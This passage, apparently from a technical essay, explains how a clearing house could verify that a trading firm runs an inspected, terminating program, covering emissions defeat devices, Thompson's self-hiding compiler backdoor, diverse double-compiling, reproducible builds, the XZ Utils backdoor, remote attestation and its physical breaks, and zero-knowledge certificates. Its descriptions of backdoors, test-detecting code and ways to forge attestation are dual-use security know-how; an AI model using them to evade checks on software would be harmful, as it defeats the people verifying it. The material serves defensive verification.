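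The team also built a tool, CurveDiff, that searched for such curves automatically. *How they did it* (2017), a jmason.ie blog post about the study, reports that the tool analysed 924 of 963 firmware images and found a defeat device in 406 of them, of which 333 had at least one active test profile. Some images for the VW Passat from December 2014 also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which rarely needs to be turned on a laboratory test stand.

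The other 73 images contained the device without an active profile. UC San Diego, where three of the researchers worked, explained that manufacturers enabled the code by entering particular parameters. Someone who read only the code could therefore have found the device without learning whether a given car used it.

Firmware is harder to read than source code, but it is the program that the car actually runs. With Huawei, HCSEC struggled to confirm that the code it inspected was the code that ran. Firmware has also provided evidence for courts. In *10 years of Dieselgate*, Domke and Burger describe studying the software of dozens of engine computers. Domke, who co-wrote the 2017 study, reports that courts recognised most of the suspicious functions as defeat devices.

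### Inspections on the vendor's terms

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened a transparency centre in Zurich in 2018, after the American government banned its products from federal agencies. There, approved visitors can read source code, examine software updates, and build the software to compare it with the public version. This is more than read-only disclosure, but visitors have far less opportunity to find problems during a short supervised visit than HCSEC's staff had.

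Source inspection did not persuade the American government to trust Kaspersky. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of the company's software in the United States after concluding that nothing short of a ban would remove the risk. The department was mainly concerned that Russia could direct the company's future conduct. Reviewing today's code does little to address that concern, because antivirus software receives frequent updates and has extensive control over the user's machine.

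TikTok made a similar offer when American officials worried about Chinese influence over its owner, ByteDance. The American software company Oracle began reviewing TikTok's code in 2022, and TikTok planned for Oracle to build the app from the code it had inspected. In a 2024 court case, the American government objected that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. Congress passed a law that year requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban.

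A joint venture took over that business in January 2026. According to Mynavi News' *TikTok、米国事業の移管を完了* (2026), the venture has promised continuing audits of the source code. Oracle hosts American users' data and owns 15% of the venture, while ByteDance keeps 19.9%. As a part owner, Oracle is no longer an outside reviewer and would lose money if its findings damaged the app.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users* that ByteDance seems to still own the underlying recommendation algorithm, which the venture licenses and retrains on American data. The licence might forbid changes to some of the algorithm's controls, and retraining might not remove a bias that was already built in. MacCarthy and Schonander want the venture to publish the licence terms and let independent researchers test how the platform behaves.

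Oracle does not appear to have published what its review found. Rozen (2026) reported in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* that the venture's security chief would appear before a House committee on 15 September. Kommersant, citing *The Information*, reports that TikTok unexpectedly withdrew from an earlier appearance scheduled for August, and that company representatives are due at a public round table on 15 December.

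### Whether accountability requires disclosure

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding the users of software to account. They focus mainly on government decisions, such as whom to audit or admit to a country.

"Accountable Algorithms" argues that publishing a program's source code is not enough, partly because a reader can't always predict what the program will do, and partly because the code doesn't show that an official used it for a particular decision. One of the paper's examples is the American visa lottery. Even if everyone could read a fair program for drawing winners, an official could run it repeatedly until a friend won, and then publish only the last draw.

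To show that disclosure is not necessary, they describe a scheme in which an agency publishes a cryptographic commitment to its decision rule before it handles any cases. For each decision, the agency then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the result came from the committed rule but does not reveal the rule. This protects trade secrets and personal data, and it prevents tax evaders from studying the audit rule to avoid being audited.

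The strongest argument for disclosure is that it deters misconduct, uncovers mistakes, and gives people a fixed text against which to judge later conduct. The evidence for deterrence is weak. Eight years of inspection did not stop Huawei's programmers from breaking the company's coding rules. Inspection may have discouraged someone from planting a backdoor, but an inspector who finds no backdoor can't tell whether anyone intended to plant one.

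There is much better evidence that source inspections find mistakes, and the Swiss case complicates the argument made by Kroll and colleagues. The voting system already used the kind of cryptographic evidence they recommend, but outsiders who read the code discovered that a cheat could forge it. Kroll and colleagues could fairly reply that the decision rule can stay secret as long as the proof system is public, but somebody would still have to read the code that creates and checks the proofs.

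A published commitment fixes the program's text without disclosing it. If the trading firm later ran a different program, a court could order it to reveal the original and compare the two. Disclosure, however, lets the clearing house learn at the start whether the original is any good.

### When the law gives access

Article 74 of the European Union's AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products, access to the source code of a high-risk AI system. They must make a reasoned request, and both of these conditions must hold:

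- They need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- They have exhausted tests, audits and other checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

The Act therefore makes access to source code a last resort, and the authorities must keep what they see confidential. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments have moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 74 gives no rights to a private counterparty.

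Some trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids a government to require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using another member's software. Regulators and courts may still demand the code for a specific investigation or proceeding if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. A general rule that foreign firms must hand over their source code before selling a program would probably breach this article, but a request for the code during an inquiry into one firm's losses would not.

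The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower rule in Article 14.17, which covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure. It also expressly allows commercial contracts to include terms about source code. Such clauses restrict governments, so a private clearing house can generally require access to source code as a condition of membership, and the membership contract determines whether that access includes building and running the program.

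### What permission to read leaves out

Each further permission lets the clearing house answer questions that it can't answer by reading alone.

| Permission | What the clearing house could find out |
|---|---|
| Read the source | Whether any visible line clears the stop flag |
| Load it into analysis tools | Whether every work unit ends, if the tools find a proof |
| Build it | Whether the disclosed files are complete and produce the program the firm supplied |
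| Run and test it | How long work units take, and whether simulated losses set the flag |

Trying to reproduce the finished product from the source code is a good test of whether the firm has disclosed everything. Someone reading Huawei's code in 2011 might have noticed references to missing parts but assumed they did not matter. An inspector who tries to build the product is much less likely to overlook the gap. The test works only if the firm also hands over its build tools and settings.

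Running the program matters most for a promise with a deadline, because the clearing house can measure how long work units take on the firm's hardware. A slow disk or an unusual batch could still take longer than anything in the test, so these measurements do not guarantee a maximum.

Tests can also mislead if the program detects them, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. A trading program might check whether its orders go to a real exchange, and ignore the stop flag only when they do. The clearing house could run a thousand simulated crises without seeing the program ignore the flag. If it reads the source, it might find the check and can then set up a test that the program handles as real trading.

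## Tying the inspected source to the running program

A clearing house that has read, built and tested a firm's trading program still has to find out whether the firm is running that program. The firm could substitute something else at any of the several steps that turn source code into a running program. Inspectors in Banbury spent years on the same problem with Huawei's equipment.

| Step | What the firm could substitute | How the clearing house could check |
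|---|---|---|
| The firm gathers the files to build | Files that differ from those under review | Compare the two sets of files |
| A compiler translates them into an executable | A compiler that adds hidden instructions | Test the compiler against a second one |
| The firm installs the executable | An executable built from other source code | Rebuild it independently and compare |
| A machine loads the executable into memory | A different executable | Have the hardware sign a statement of what it loaded |
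| The machine keeps running it | A different program later, or a second program elsewhere | Repeat the check, and let only the checked program trade |

### A compiler that hides its own changes

An executable is the file of machine instructions that a processor runs, and a compiler is the program that produces it from source code. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how he had altered a compiler so that nobody could find the change by reading source code. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use each version to build the next. Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, exploited this in three steps:

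1. He added a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler translates the Unix login program, it inserts code that accepts a secret password as well as the user's own.
2. He added a second rule. When the compiler translates its own source, it inserts both rules.
3. He compiled the altered source, installed the result as the official compiler, and restored the original source.

After that, the source code of the login program and of the compiler was clean, but every new compiler built with the altered one contained both rules.

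A dishonest firm could plant a rule in its compiler that recognises the line where the trading program reads its stop flag and translates it as if the flag were always clear. The termination proof would still be correct for the source code. If the clearing house rebuilt the program with the firm's compiler, it would get the same defective executable.

### Testing one compiler against another

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave a way to detect such a change. Let s be the source code of the firm's compiler, A the executable of that compiler, and T a second compiler that somebody else made. Write T(s) for the executable that T produces from s. The clearing house then does the following:

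1. It compiles s with T, which gives B = T(s).
2. It compiles s again with B, which gives C = B(s).
3. It compares C with A, bit by bit.

B will almost certainly differ from A, because T chooses different machine instructions. But if A and B are both faithful translations of s, they produce the same output from the same input, so B(s) = A(s). If A also reproduces itself when it compiles s, then A(s) = A, and so C = A.

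Suppose that A contains Thompson's two rules and T does not. Then B and C are both clean compilers. A has instructions that C lacks, so the comparison fails.

The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and it needs T to translate s faithfully. T may have bugs, or even a hidden rule, as long as they do not affect this one translation. It can also be very slow, because the clearing house uses it only once. The check fails if T contains the same hidden rules as A, so the clearing house should choose T, preferably from another supplier, without telling the firm its choice in advance.

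Wheeler formally proved that a match shows the compiler corresponds to its source. He also tried the method on four compilers, including GCC (a large, widely used C compiler) and a small Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate attack.

A match does not show that the compiler's source is harmless. Somebody still has to read it, and a modern compiler can have millions of lines. Thompson also warned that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could contain a similar trick, which would be harder to find at each lower level. The clearing house can reduce this risk by compiling on a machine that the firm has never touched.

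### Rebuilding the executable

The clearing house can build the trading program with a compiler it trusts and compare the result with the firm's executable. This works only if the build is reproducible, which means that anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Many builds fail this test for innocent reasons. For example, a compiler that writes the current time into its output will produce a different file every second. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) lists such timestamps as the most common cause, followed by the names of the folders where the build took place.

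Debian, a free operating system that consists of tens of thousands of packages, is one of the largest tests of the idea. Volunteers rebuild the packages that Debian distributes and compare the results. Levsen gave these figures for 9 May 2026, where amd64 means packages for ordinary PC processors:

| Part of Debian | Packages reproduced | Source packages with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Next release ("forky"), amd64 | 97.2% | 512 |
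| Next release, packages for any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| Current release ("trixie"), amd64 | 95.6% | 803 |
| Current release, packages for any processor | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| Security updates to the current release, amd64 | 82.7% | 15 |

Debian has started to enforce reproducibility. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages" and that its software now keeps a package out of the next release if it is new and nobody can reproduce it, or if it was reproducible and no longer is. Existing packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now, and the release team may grant exceptions.

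Even when a high percentage of packages are reproducible, many on one machine can remain unchecked. In an example from Levsen's talk, a computer had 2,268 packages, of which 60 were not reproducible. If the firm's server were similar, any of the 60 could contain a change that interferes with the trading program. The firm should therefore install as few packages as possible.

The rebuild also has to reproduce the file in use. Debian has an older service, run by the Reproducible Builds project, that builds each package repeatedly while deliberately varying the conditions. The project lists 95.4% of the next release's amd64 packages as passing. These tests are good for finding fragile builds, but they don't check the file a user downloaded. In a follow-up message, Gevers stressed that users need to know whether others can reproduce the files they actually use. Likewise, the clearing house must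 reproduce the firm's installed executable, since two builds of its own could match even if the firm had installed a different program.

Exact rebuilds are less common outside Debian. In its July report, Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study of 12,180 popular releases on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Two automatic tools reproduced only 15.4% and 19.1% of the published files exactly. When the researchers ignored differences they could show were harmless, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source matched. A counterparty that accepts this weaker match has to trust the rules about which differences are harmless.

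Reproducibility can also be lost over time. The July report covers another study, of 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. When rebuilt, 83% of them built successfully, and 94% of those were still identical, or about 78% of the total. Missing components caused most of the failures. The clearing house should therefore rebuild the trading program as soon as the firm delivers it, and keep a copy of every tool and library it used.

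### When the release differs from the repository

A perfect rebuild does not help if the clearing house builds from files that nobody reviewed. In March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using an unusual amount of processor time. He traced the problem to a backdoor that someone had planted in XZ Utils, a common set of compression tools.

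Developers keep the working copy of a project's source in a repository, where others can examine every change. They often publish releases as separate archives, and distributions such as Debian build from these. The attacker, who had become a co-maintainer of XZ Utils, exploited this separation. As Julien Malka explains, the repository contained machine code disguised as compressed test files, but only the release archive contained the altered build script that activated it.

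A reviewer who read all the code in the repository would have missed the altered script. Rebuilding from the release archive would not have exposed the backdoor either, because every rebuild would have produced the same backdoored result. Comparing a build from the archive with one from the repository could have revealed the difference.

Matching a release to its repository version can be difficult because release archives often contain generated files that the repository lacks. The July report from Reproducible Builds describes VCAligner, a tool that finds the matching version by comparing file contents. Its developers tested it on 2,984 Python packages and found that relying on version labels seemed to work for only 85% of them.

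The clearing house can avoid the problem by refusing separate release archives. It computes a hash of all the files it has reviewed, including scripts and test data, and builds only from those files. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, computed so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. If the firm later changes one character of a build script, the hash changes.

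### Remote attestation step by step

So far the clearing house knows which executable the source code produces. To learn whether the firm's machine has loaded it, the clearing house can use remote attestation. Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators, and can produce a signed report about what it contains. In simplified form, a check of the trading program goes like this:

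1. **Reference value.** The clearing house builds the trading program, together with the small operating system it runs on, and computes the hash R of the result.
2. **Measurement.** When the firm starts the program on Monday at 07:00, the processor computes the hash M of what it loads and stores M where the program cannot change it.
3. **Challenge.** On Tuesday at 09:00:00, the clearing house sends the machine a random number N that it has never used before.
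4. **Quote.** The processor signs M, N and its own firmware version, using a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. This signed report is called a quote, and it reaches the clearing house at 09:00:02.
5. **Comparison.** The clearing house checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then checks that N is the number it sent, that the firmware is recent enough, and that M = R.

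Many systems measure several components in turn. A common method starts with a fixed value M₀ and, for each component c that the machine loads, computes

Mₖ = h(Mₖ₋₁, h(c)),

where h is the hash function. A component that loads later can add to this record but cannot undo it, because it would have to find an input that takes h back to an earlier value.

Without the random number N, the firm could run the inspected program once, save the quote, and send it again every day while running something else. The firmware version matters because manufacturers find flaws in their own attestation systems. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes how the company updates the components that users have to trust, and how outside parties can use attestation to check that a machine has installed the updates.

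The comparison M = R depends on a reproducible build. Without one, the clearing house would know which hash the machine reported but not which source code the program came from. One alternative is to attest the build itself. The May 2026 report by Reproducible Builds describes Kettle, a system by André Arko and Amean Asad that compiles source code inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware signs a record that links the source code, the tools and the finished executable. The clearing house would then not have to build the program itself, but it would have to trust the hardware for the build as well as for the running program.

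### What a valid quote leaves open

In this example, the quote shows that the firm's processor loaded the reviewed program on Monday at 07:00, and that the processor could still report this on Tuesday between 09:00:00 and 09:00:02. At 09:00:03 the firm could shut the environment down and start a different program. The clearing house could send a challenge every minute, but that would only shorten the gaps between checks.

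A quote also does not show that the reviewed program is the only one trading. The firm could leave it idle on one server, where it would answer every challenge correctly, and trade from another server with a program that ignores the stop flag.

The measurement also covers only what the machine loaded at the start. If the program later reads a configuration file or a learned model, the clearing house needs a separate hash for it. If an attacker used a bug to change the program while it was running, M would not change.

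A good way to narrow these gaps is to tie permission to trade to the attested program. When it starts, the program creates a secret key and a matching public key, and includes the public key in the quote. The clearing house passes the public key to the exchange, which accepts only orders from the firm that are signed with the secret key. A different program on another server could not sign valid orders. The reviewed source must never reveal the secret key. The exchange must also register only one key at a time, or the firm could start a second copy and trade with both.

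This design requires the exchange to check every order, not just to check that an attested machine is on the other end of the connection. Checking the connection alone has proved unreliable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a quote to a connection, and that none ruled out redirection to another machine.

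### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation on a large scale for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle alone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduces the system, which is meant to keep users' data hidden from everyone else, including Apple. Willison (2024) quotes the company's main promise, that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software.

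Apple publishes the software images for its servers and records them in a log that it can add to but cannot secretly rewrite. The user's device checks a server's attestation against this log before sending a request. If Apple installed unlisted software on a server, devices would not send it requests. If Apple listed harmful software, outside researchers could find it in the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools the company released to help them look.

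A firm with many counterparties could show each of them a different version of its program in private comparisons. A public log helps guard against this because all the counterparties who check it see the same list of versions.

Apple's system works because the user's device withholds something the server needs until the check succeeds. A clearing house can do something similar if it can persuade the exchange to refuse unattested orders. But Apple also designs the processors that produce the attestation, so its users have to trust the operator's own hardware. A trading firm would normally buy processors from a company such as Intel or AMD, which has no obvious reason to help it deceive a clearing house.

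### When the operator owns the machine

Attestation is much weaker if the operator can tamper with the processor's surroundings. In 2025, several groups of researchers with physical access to servers defeated the protections of current trusted execution environments. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* says that entire industries rely on the affected Intel, AMD and Nvidia products. Intel acknowledged that two of the attacks could expose the keys that sign quotes for one of its systems. Anyone who obtains such a key can sign a false quote containing the hash of the reviewed program, whatever the machine is running.

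The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to protect against this. Intel (2025) said that the latest research did not change its position that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigation in its October 2025 security bulletin. AMD has sometimes provided updates for attacks it considered out of scope, as it did for another physical attack in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But when researchers announced a further attack in September 2026, both companies said that it was also out of scope, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

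This position is reasonable for cloud computing, the main use of these processors. A customer who rents a server wants protection from other customers, hackers and dishonest administrators, and can hope that guards and locked doors will keep intruders away from the hardware. But when a trading firm promises a clearing house that its program will stop, the firm usually owns the server and has the keys to the room. The clearing house therefore most needs to worry about the kind of attacker that the manufacturers exclude.

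Better hardware may eventually help. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips to protect from physical attacks* reports that AMD has designed chips with a built-in sensor layer that detects tampering and prevents the chip from starting. The chips are specialised, not server processors, and samples are due in the second half of 2027. AMD says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof.

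For now, the clearing house should rely on attestation only if someone other than the firm controls access to the machine. The firm could place its server in a data centre run by the exchange, with seals and cameras that both parties have approved. To produce a false quote, the firm would then need a break-in or an accomplice, which is much riskier than opening a server on its own premises.

### Running the program in public

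A blockchain such as Ethereum removes the need to trust any one machine. If the firm ran an altered smart contract on its own computer, the rest of the network would reject the result. The contract's compiled code is public, so anyone can compile the published source and compare the result with the code on the blockchain.

The code can still change, however, if the author has planned for it. Many contracts have two parts. Users send their requests to a proxy, a short contract that looks up the address of a second contract and runs the code it finds there:

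```
on any request:
    run the code at the address stored in "current version"

on a request from the owner:
    change "current version" to a new address
```

The proxy's own code never changes, and the current version of the code it points to has a correct stop condition. But the owner can replace that version tomorrow with one that has no stop condition, without moving the contract or its money. Developers use proxies because they could not otherwise fix bugs. The clearing house should find out who can change the stored address and whether there is a compulsory delay before a change takes effect. If the delay is seven days, the clearing house has a week to read the new code and object.

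A high-speed trading program could not run on Ethereum, which adds a block of transactions only about every twelve seconds. Running it there would also reveal the firm's strategy to competitors. A contract could instead hold the firm's collateral and prevent withdrawals once losses pass the limit. The contract would need reliable data on the losses. It could not stop a program on the firm's own server, but it could protect the money the clearing house might need.

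### Hardware that both sides can inspect

Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of the problem. To confirm that an object is a real warhead, they need to measure its radiation, but detailed measurements would reveal secrets about its design. The two countries therefore need a device that reports only "match" or "no match". The country that owns the warhead worries that the device will leak the measurements, and the inspectors worry that it will report a false match.

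*Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*, by Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser (2019), describes a prototype built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early home computers. Kütt and Glaser argue that the processor's designers could not have foreseen its use in verifying the dismantlement of nuclear weapons, so the designers are very unlikely to have hidden a backdoor for that purpose. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, compared with billions in a modern server processor, and specialists can examine the whole circuit under a microscope.

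The trading program is far too demanding for a 6502, but a simple device could control the only network line from which the exchange accepts the firm's orders. Suppose that the device enforces a ten-minute lease on that line. For a day with 144 such periods, the clearing house picks a secret number c₁₄₄ and uses a hash function h to compute

c₁₄₃ = h(c₁₄₄), c₁₄₂ = h(c₁₄₃), and so on down to c₀.

Both parties watch as the clearing house loads c₀ into the device. To open the line during period k, the clearing house sends cₖ, and the device checks that applying h to it k times gives c₀. The firm cannot work out the next number from earlier ones, because that would mean reversing h. Saved numbers do not help either, since each works only in its own period.

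The device needs an accurate clock and a case that neither party can open unnoticed. Both parties could choose its parts at random from a larger batch and take apart some of the remaining parts to inspect them. The clearing house would then not need to know what program the firm runs, as long as the exchange accepts the firm's orders only through this line. The device would stop the firm from trading on that exchange, but the program could keep running.

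### Rebuilding the operator under supervision

Tim Freeman proposed a more radical solution for AI agents that want to prove their source code to each other. An agent cannot simply hand over a copy of its code, because the other agent has no way of knowing that it is the code that runs. Under Freeman's proposal, the agent lets itself be replaced:

1. The two agents agree on the source code of a successor.
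2. They jointly supervise the construction of a new machine that runs this code.
3. The old agent transfers all its resources to the successor and shuts down.

The other agent needs to know how the successor was created and that the successor now controls the resources that matter, but nothing about the old agent's code.

The trading firm could do something similar without an AI agent. The clearing house buys a new server from a supplier of its choice, and staff from both sides watch as a trusted compiler builds the reviewed program and an engineer installs it. The exchange then cancels all the firm's trading keys and issues a new one to the new server. Any programs left on the old servers can no longer trade under the firm's name.

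Both parties would have to guard the new server afterwards and repeat the procedure whenever the firm updated the program. The transfer of resources is also hard to verify. The clearing house can confirm that the exchange has cancelled the old keys, but the firm might have kept an account at another exchange or in a subsidiary's name.

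## Certificates that can be checked without seeing the source

So far, every check on the program itself has required the trading firm to show its code to an outsider. The firm may well refuse, since anyone who reads the code can copy its strategy. It could instead supply a certificate, which is evidence about the program that is easier to check than to find. Certificates differ a good deal in how much they reveal and in what the clearing house must trust.

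### Proof-carrying code

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described in 1997 how a computer can safely run a program that comes from a stranger. The supplier attaches a proof and the recipient checks it:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory the program may read.
2. The supplier compiles the program and writes down, for each loop, a fact that holds on every pass.
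3. From the machine code and these facts, a short procedure computes a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof along with the machine code.
5. The recipient computes the formula again, checks each step of the proof, and then runs the program.

The recipient has to trust its own policy, the procedure that computes the formula, and a simple proof checker, but not the supplier. If somebody alters the code or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered code also obeys the policy. The recipient does not have to trust the compiler either. The formula is computed from the machine code, so the proof has to cover any instructions inserted by a compiler like Thompson's. Checking can be fast. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) needed 1 to 3 milliseconds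 to check the proofs for several packet filters, small programs that select network messages.

Necula's system does not prove that a program halts, because his theorem covers the final state only if the program reaches one. But halting within a fixed limit is a safety property, so a policy can require it. For example, the policy could require a counter that rises by one on every pass through the work unit's loop, and forbid the counter from exceeding 2,733. A proof that the program obeys this policy would also prove that the loop ends.

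The trading firm has a problem because the clearing house receives both the machine code and an explanation of it. A proof that the work unit ends has to show that y rises on every pass and that x falls once y is positive, which is nearly everything the loop does. In *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, Chaki, Schallhart and Veith argue that publishing a proof of any interesting property amounts to revealing the program's internal logic.

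### A sealed machine at the supplier's site

Chaki and colleagues' alternative, which they first presented in 2007, uses a server that neither side fully controls. They call it an amanat, after the noble hostages who once guaranteed treaties. In slightly simplified form, the protocol goes like this:

1. The customer puts a secret signing key into the server, and the two sides install it at the supplier's site. Everything the server sends or receives passes through a filter that the supplier controls.
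2. The two sides agree on a compiler and a verification tool. The customer signs both, and the server accepts no others.
3. The server chooses the random numbers it will need for its signatures, encrypts each one under a separate key, and sends them to the supplier.
4. The supplier gives the server its source code. The server verifies the code and compiles it.
5. The server signs the verdict and the executable together, using the next random number, and gives the supplier the key to that number.
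6. The supplier repeats the verification and the compilation, and checks that the signature uses the number fixed in step 3. If everything matches, it forwards the verdict, the executable and the signature to the customer, who checks the signature.

The server must fix its random numbers before it sees the source code. Otherwise, a server prepared by the customer could hide pieces of the code in the signature, which contains bits that look random to the supplier. The encryption keeps the supplier from learning the numbers early, because knowing them early might help it forge a signature.

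Chaki and colleagues prove two theorems about the protocol:

- **Secrecy.** Whatever the customer learns about the source is contained in the executable and the verdict, or follows from them. This holds without any cryptographic assumption.
- **Conformance.** If the customer accepts the signature, the executable and the verdict came from the same source code, except with negligible probability. This assumes that the encryption and signature schemes are secure and that the supplier's computing power is limited.

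The clearing house could choose a termination prover such as Terminator as the verification tool. The clearing house does not need the executable itself, so the server could sign a hash of it instead, which would also keep the compiled strategy secret.

The conformance theorem also assumes that the supplier cannot extract the signing key from the server, which depends on a physical seal. Chaki and colleagues suggest checking the seal after the verification and before anyone uses the software, so that the supplier has nothing to gain by breaking it. This works only if every break-in leaves a mark, because a supplier that copied the key unnoticed could sign the verdict "terminates" for any program. The two sides could instead place the server with a trusted third party, which would need only the skill to host it, but the encrypted source code would then have to leave the supplier's premises.

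Chaki and colleagues considered zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal only that a claim is true and need no sealed machine, but rejected them as impractical. The verification tools of the time seldom produced proofs detailed enough.

### A public promise about a secret program

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to model checking, which establishes that every run of a system meets a specification. The researchers describe their method as the first of its kind. The specification and a ranking function are public, but the system is secret. The prover publishes a cryptographic commitment to the system and so cannot swap it for another during the proof.

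The specification can be the promise to stop, □(flag set → ◇halted). Berrang and colleagues consider only infinite executions, so a halted program again repeats its final state. The method then looks for executions that break the promise, using a small automaton that follows the program step by step:

- In state q₀, the automaton may stay where it is whatever the program does. If the flag is set and the program has not halted, it may also move to q₁.
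- In state q₁, it may stay only as long as the program has not halted.

An execution breaks the promise exactly when the automaton can move to q₁ and stay there forever. To rule this out, the certificate gives a value V, either a whole number or infinity, to every combination of a program state and an automaton state. It has to obey three rules:

- V is finite at the start.
- V never rises from a finite value.
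- V falls with every step that the automaton takes within q₁.

Since a whole number cannot fall forever, the automaton cannot stay in q₁ forever.

The trading program's work unit, which repeats x = x − y and y = y + 1 while x is positive, has a certificate of this kind. Suppose, as before, that the program accepts only batches with x up to 1,000,000 and y between −1,000 and 1,000. In q₁, V can take these values:

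| Where the program is, with the flag set | V |
|---|---|
| In the work unit, y ≤ 0 | x − 1,001y + 2 |
| In the work unit, y ≥ 1 | x + 1 |
| About to read the flag | 1 |
| Halted | 0 |

Starting from x = 5 and y = −2, V takes the values 2009, 1010, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 1, 0. V is infinite in q₁ when the flag is clear, so a step that cleared the flag would raise V from a finite value to infinity and break the second rule. The certificate therefore also proves that no step clears the flag.

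In q₀, V can stay at 2,001,002, the table's largest value for a permitted batch, so the program halts within about two million steps of the flag being set. The true maximum is under three thousand, and a more complicated certificate could get closer to it. But because V is a whole number, the program whose batches could be of any size has no certificate of this kind, even though it always stops. Berrang and colleagues accept such gaps.

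### How the firm proves it without showing the program

Berrang and colleagues offer two ways to prove that a secret program obeys the rules for V.

The explicit-state scheme goes through every pair of program states. V is public, so both sides can list the pairs (s, s′) that would break a rule if the program could step from s to s′. The firm must show that its program takes none of these forbidden steps. It commits to a polynomial that equals 1 at every pair that is a real step of the program and 0 at every other pair. To show that the polynomial is zero at every forbidden pair, the firm proves that it is a multiple of the product for all those pairs, just as a polynomial that is zero at 2 and at 5 is a multiple of (X − 2)(X − 5). The proof consists of two short values, however many states the program has.

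To set up this scheme, somebody computes public parameters from a secret number and then deletes the number. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs, which is much the same weakness that Lewis and colleagues found in the Swiss voting system. Berrang and colleagues assume an honest setup. Many parties could carry out the setup jointly, and the clearing house should insist on taking part.

The symbolic scheme avoids listing states but accepts only programs whose steps are linear rules on integers, such as x = x − y. Each rule for V becomes a claim that certain inequalities have no common solution. For example, write x′ for the new value of x, and suppose that y is at least 1 and that V does not fall while the unit is running. Then:

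- x′ − x + y ≤ 0, from the secret program
- x − x′ ≤ 0, because V does not fall
- −y ≤ −1, because y is at least 1

Adding the three lines gives 0 ≤ −1, so this can never happen. By Farkas' lemma, whenever linear inequalities have no rational solution, multiplying them by suitable non-negative numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction like this one. The firm commits to the coefficients of its program and to the multipliers, and proves in zero knowledge that the sum is a contradiction.

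A program may need thousands of such proofs. To save time, the firm multiplies each one by a power of a random number r and combines them all. Multiplying the combined quantities also produces cross terms, which mix data from different proofs. If the exponents were 0, 1 and 2, the cross term from the first and third proofs would have the same power of r as the second proof's own term (0 + 2 = 1 + 1), so a cheat could hide an error. Berrang and colleagues therefore use exponents such as 0, 1, 3 and 4, no three of which are evenly spaced.

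They tested both schemes on models of three protocols, using a machine with 32 virtual processors and 64 GiB of memory. DHCP gives a device its network address. The times are for proving, then checking.

| Model | States (about) | Explicit-state scheme | Symbolic scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection handshake | 800 | 6 s, 0.6 s | 1 min, 10 s |
| DHCP, short waits | 3,600 | 1 min, 38 s | 25 min, 3 min |
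| DHCP, long waits | 2,000,000 | not run | 25 min, 3 min |
| Scheduler for 4 processes | 300 | 0.7 s, 0.3 s | 68 min, 8 min |
| Scheduler for 5 processes | 1,200 | 12 s, 3 s | out of memory |

The explicit-state times exclude the time spent listing the forbidden pairs, which took half an hour for the smaller DHCP model and more than the two-hour limit for larger ones. The symbolic scheme takes the same time whether the DHCP client waits for 7 units or 10,000, but it slows down sharply as the number of rules grows. It should work well for the trading program's work unit, since the loop has very few rules and x can have more than a million values. A million-line program would be far too large for it, even if somebody could express the program in linear rules.

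The proof and the commitment reveal nothing about the program if the verifier follows the protocol, but the public parts can still reveal a lot. From the values in the table above, a competitor can learn that y rises towards zero, that it does not start below −1,000, and that x shrinks afterwards. Berrang and colleagues warn that in the extreme case a certificate could determine the whole program, and they leave open how to choose certificates that reveal little. The firm could reduce the leak by adding a counter that cuts each work unit off after 2,733 rounds and using only the counter in V, so that the clearing house would learn the limit and little about the trading.

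### Keeping the proof secret as well

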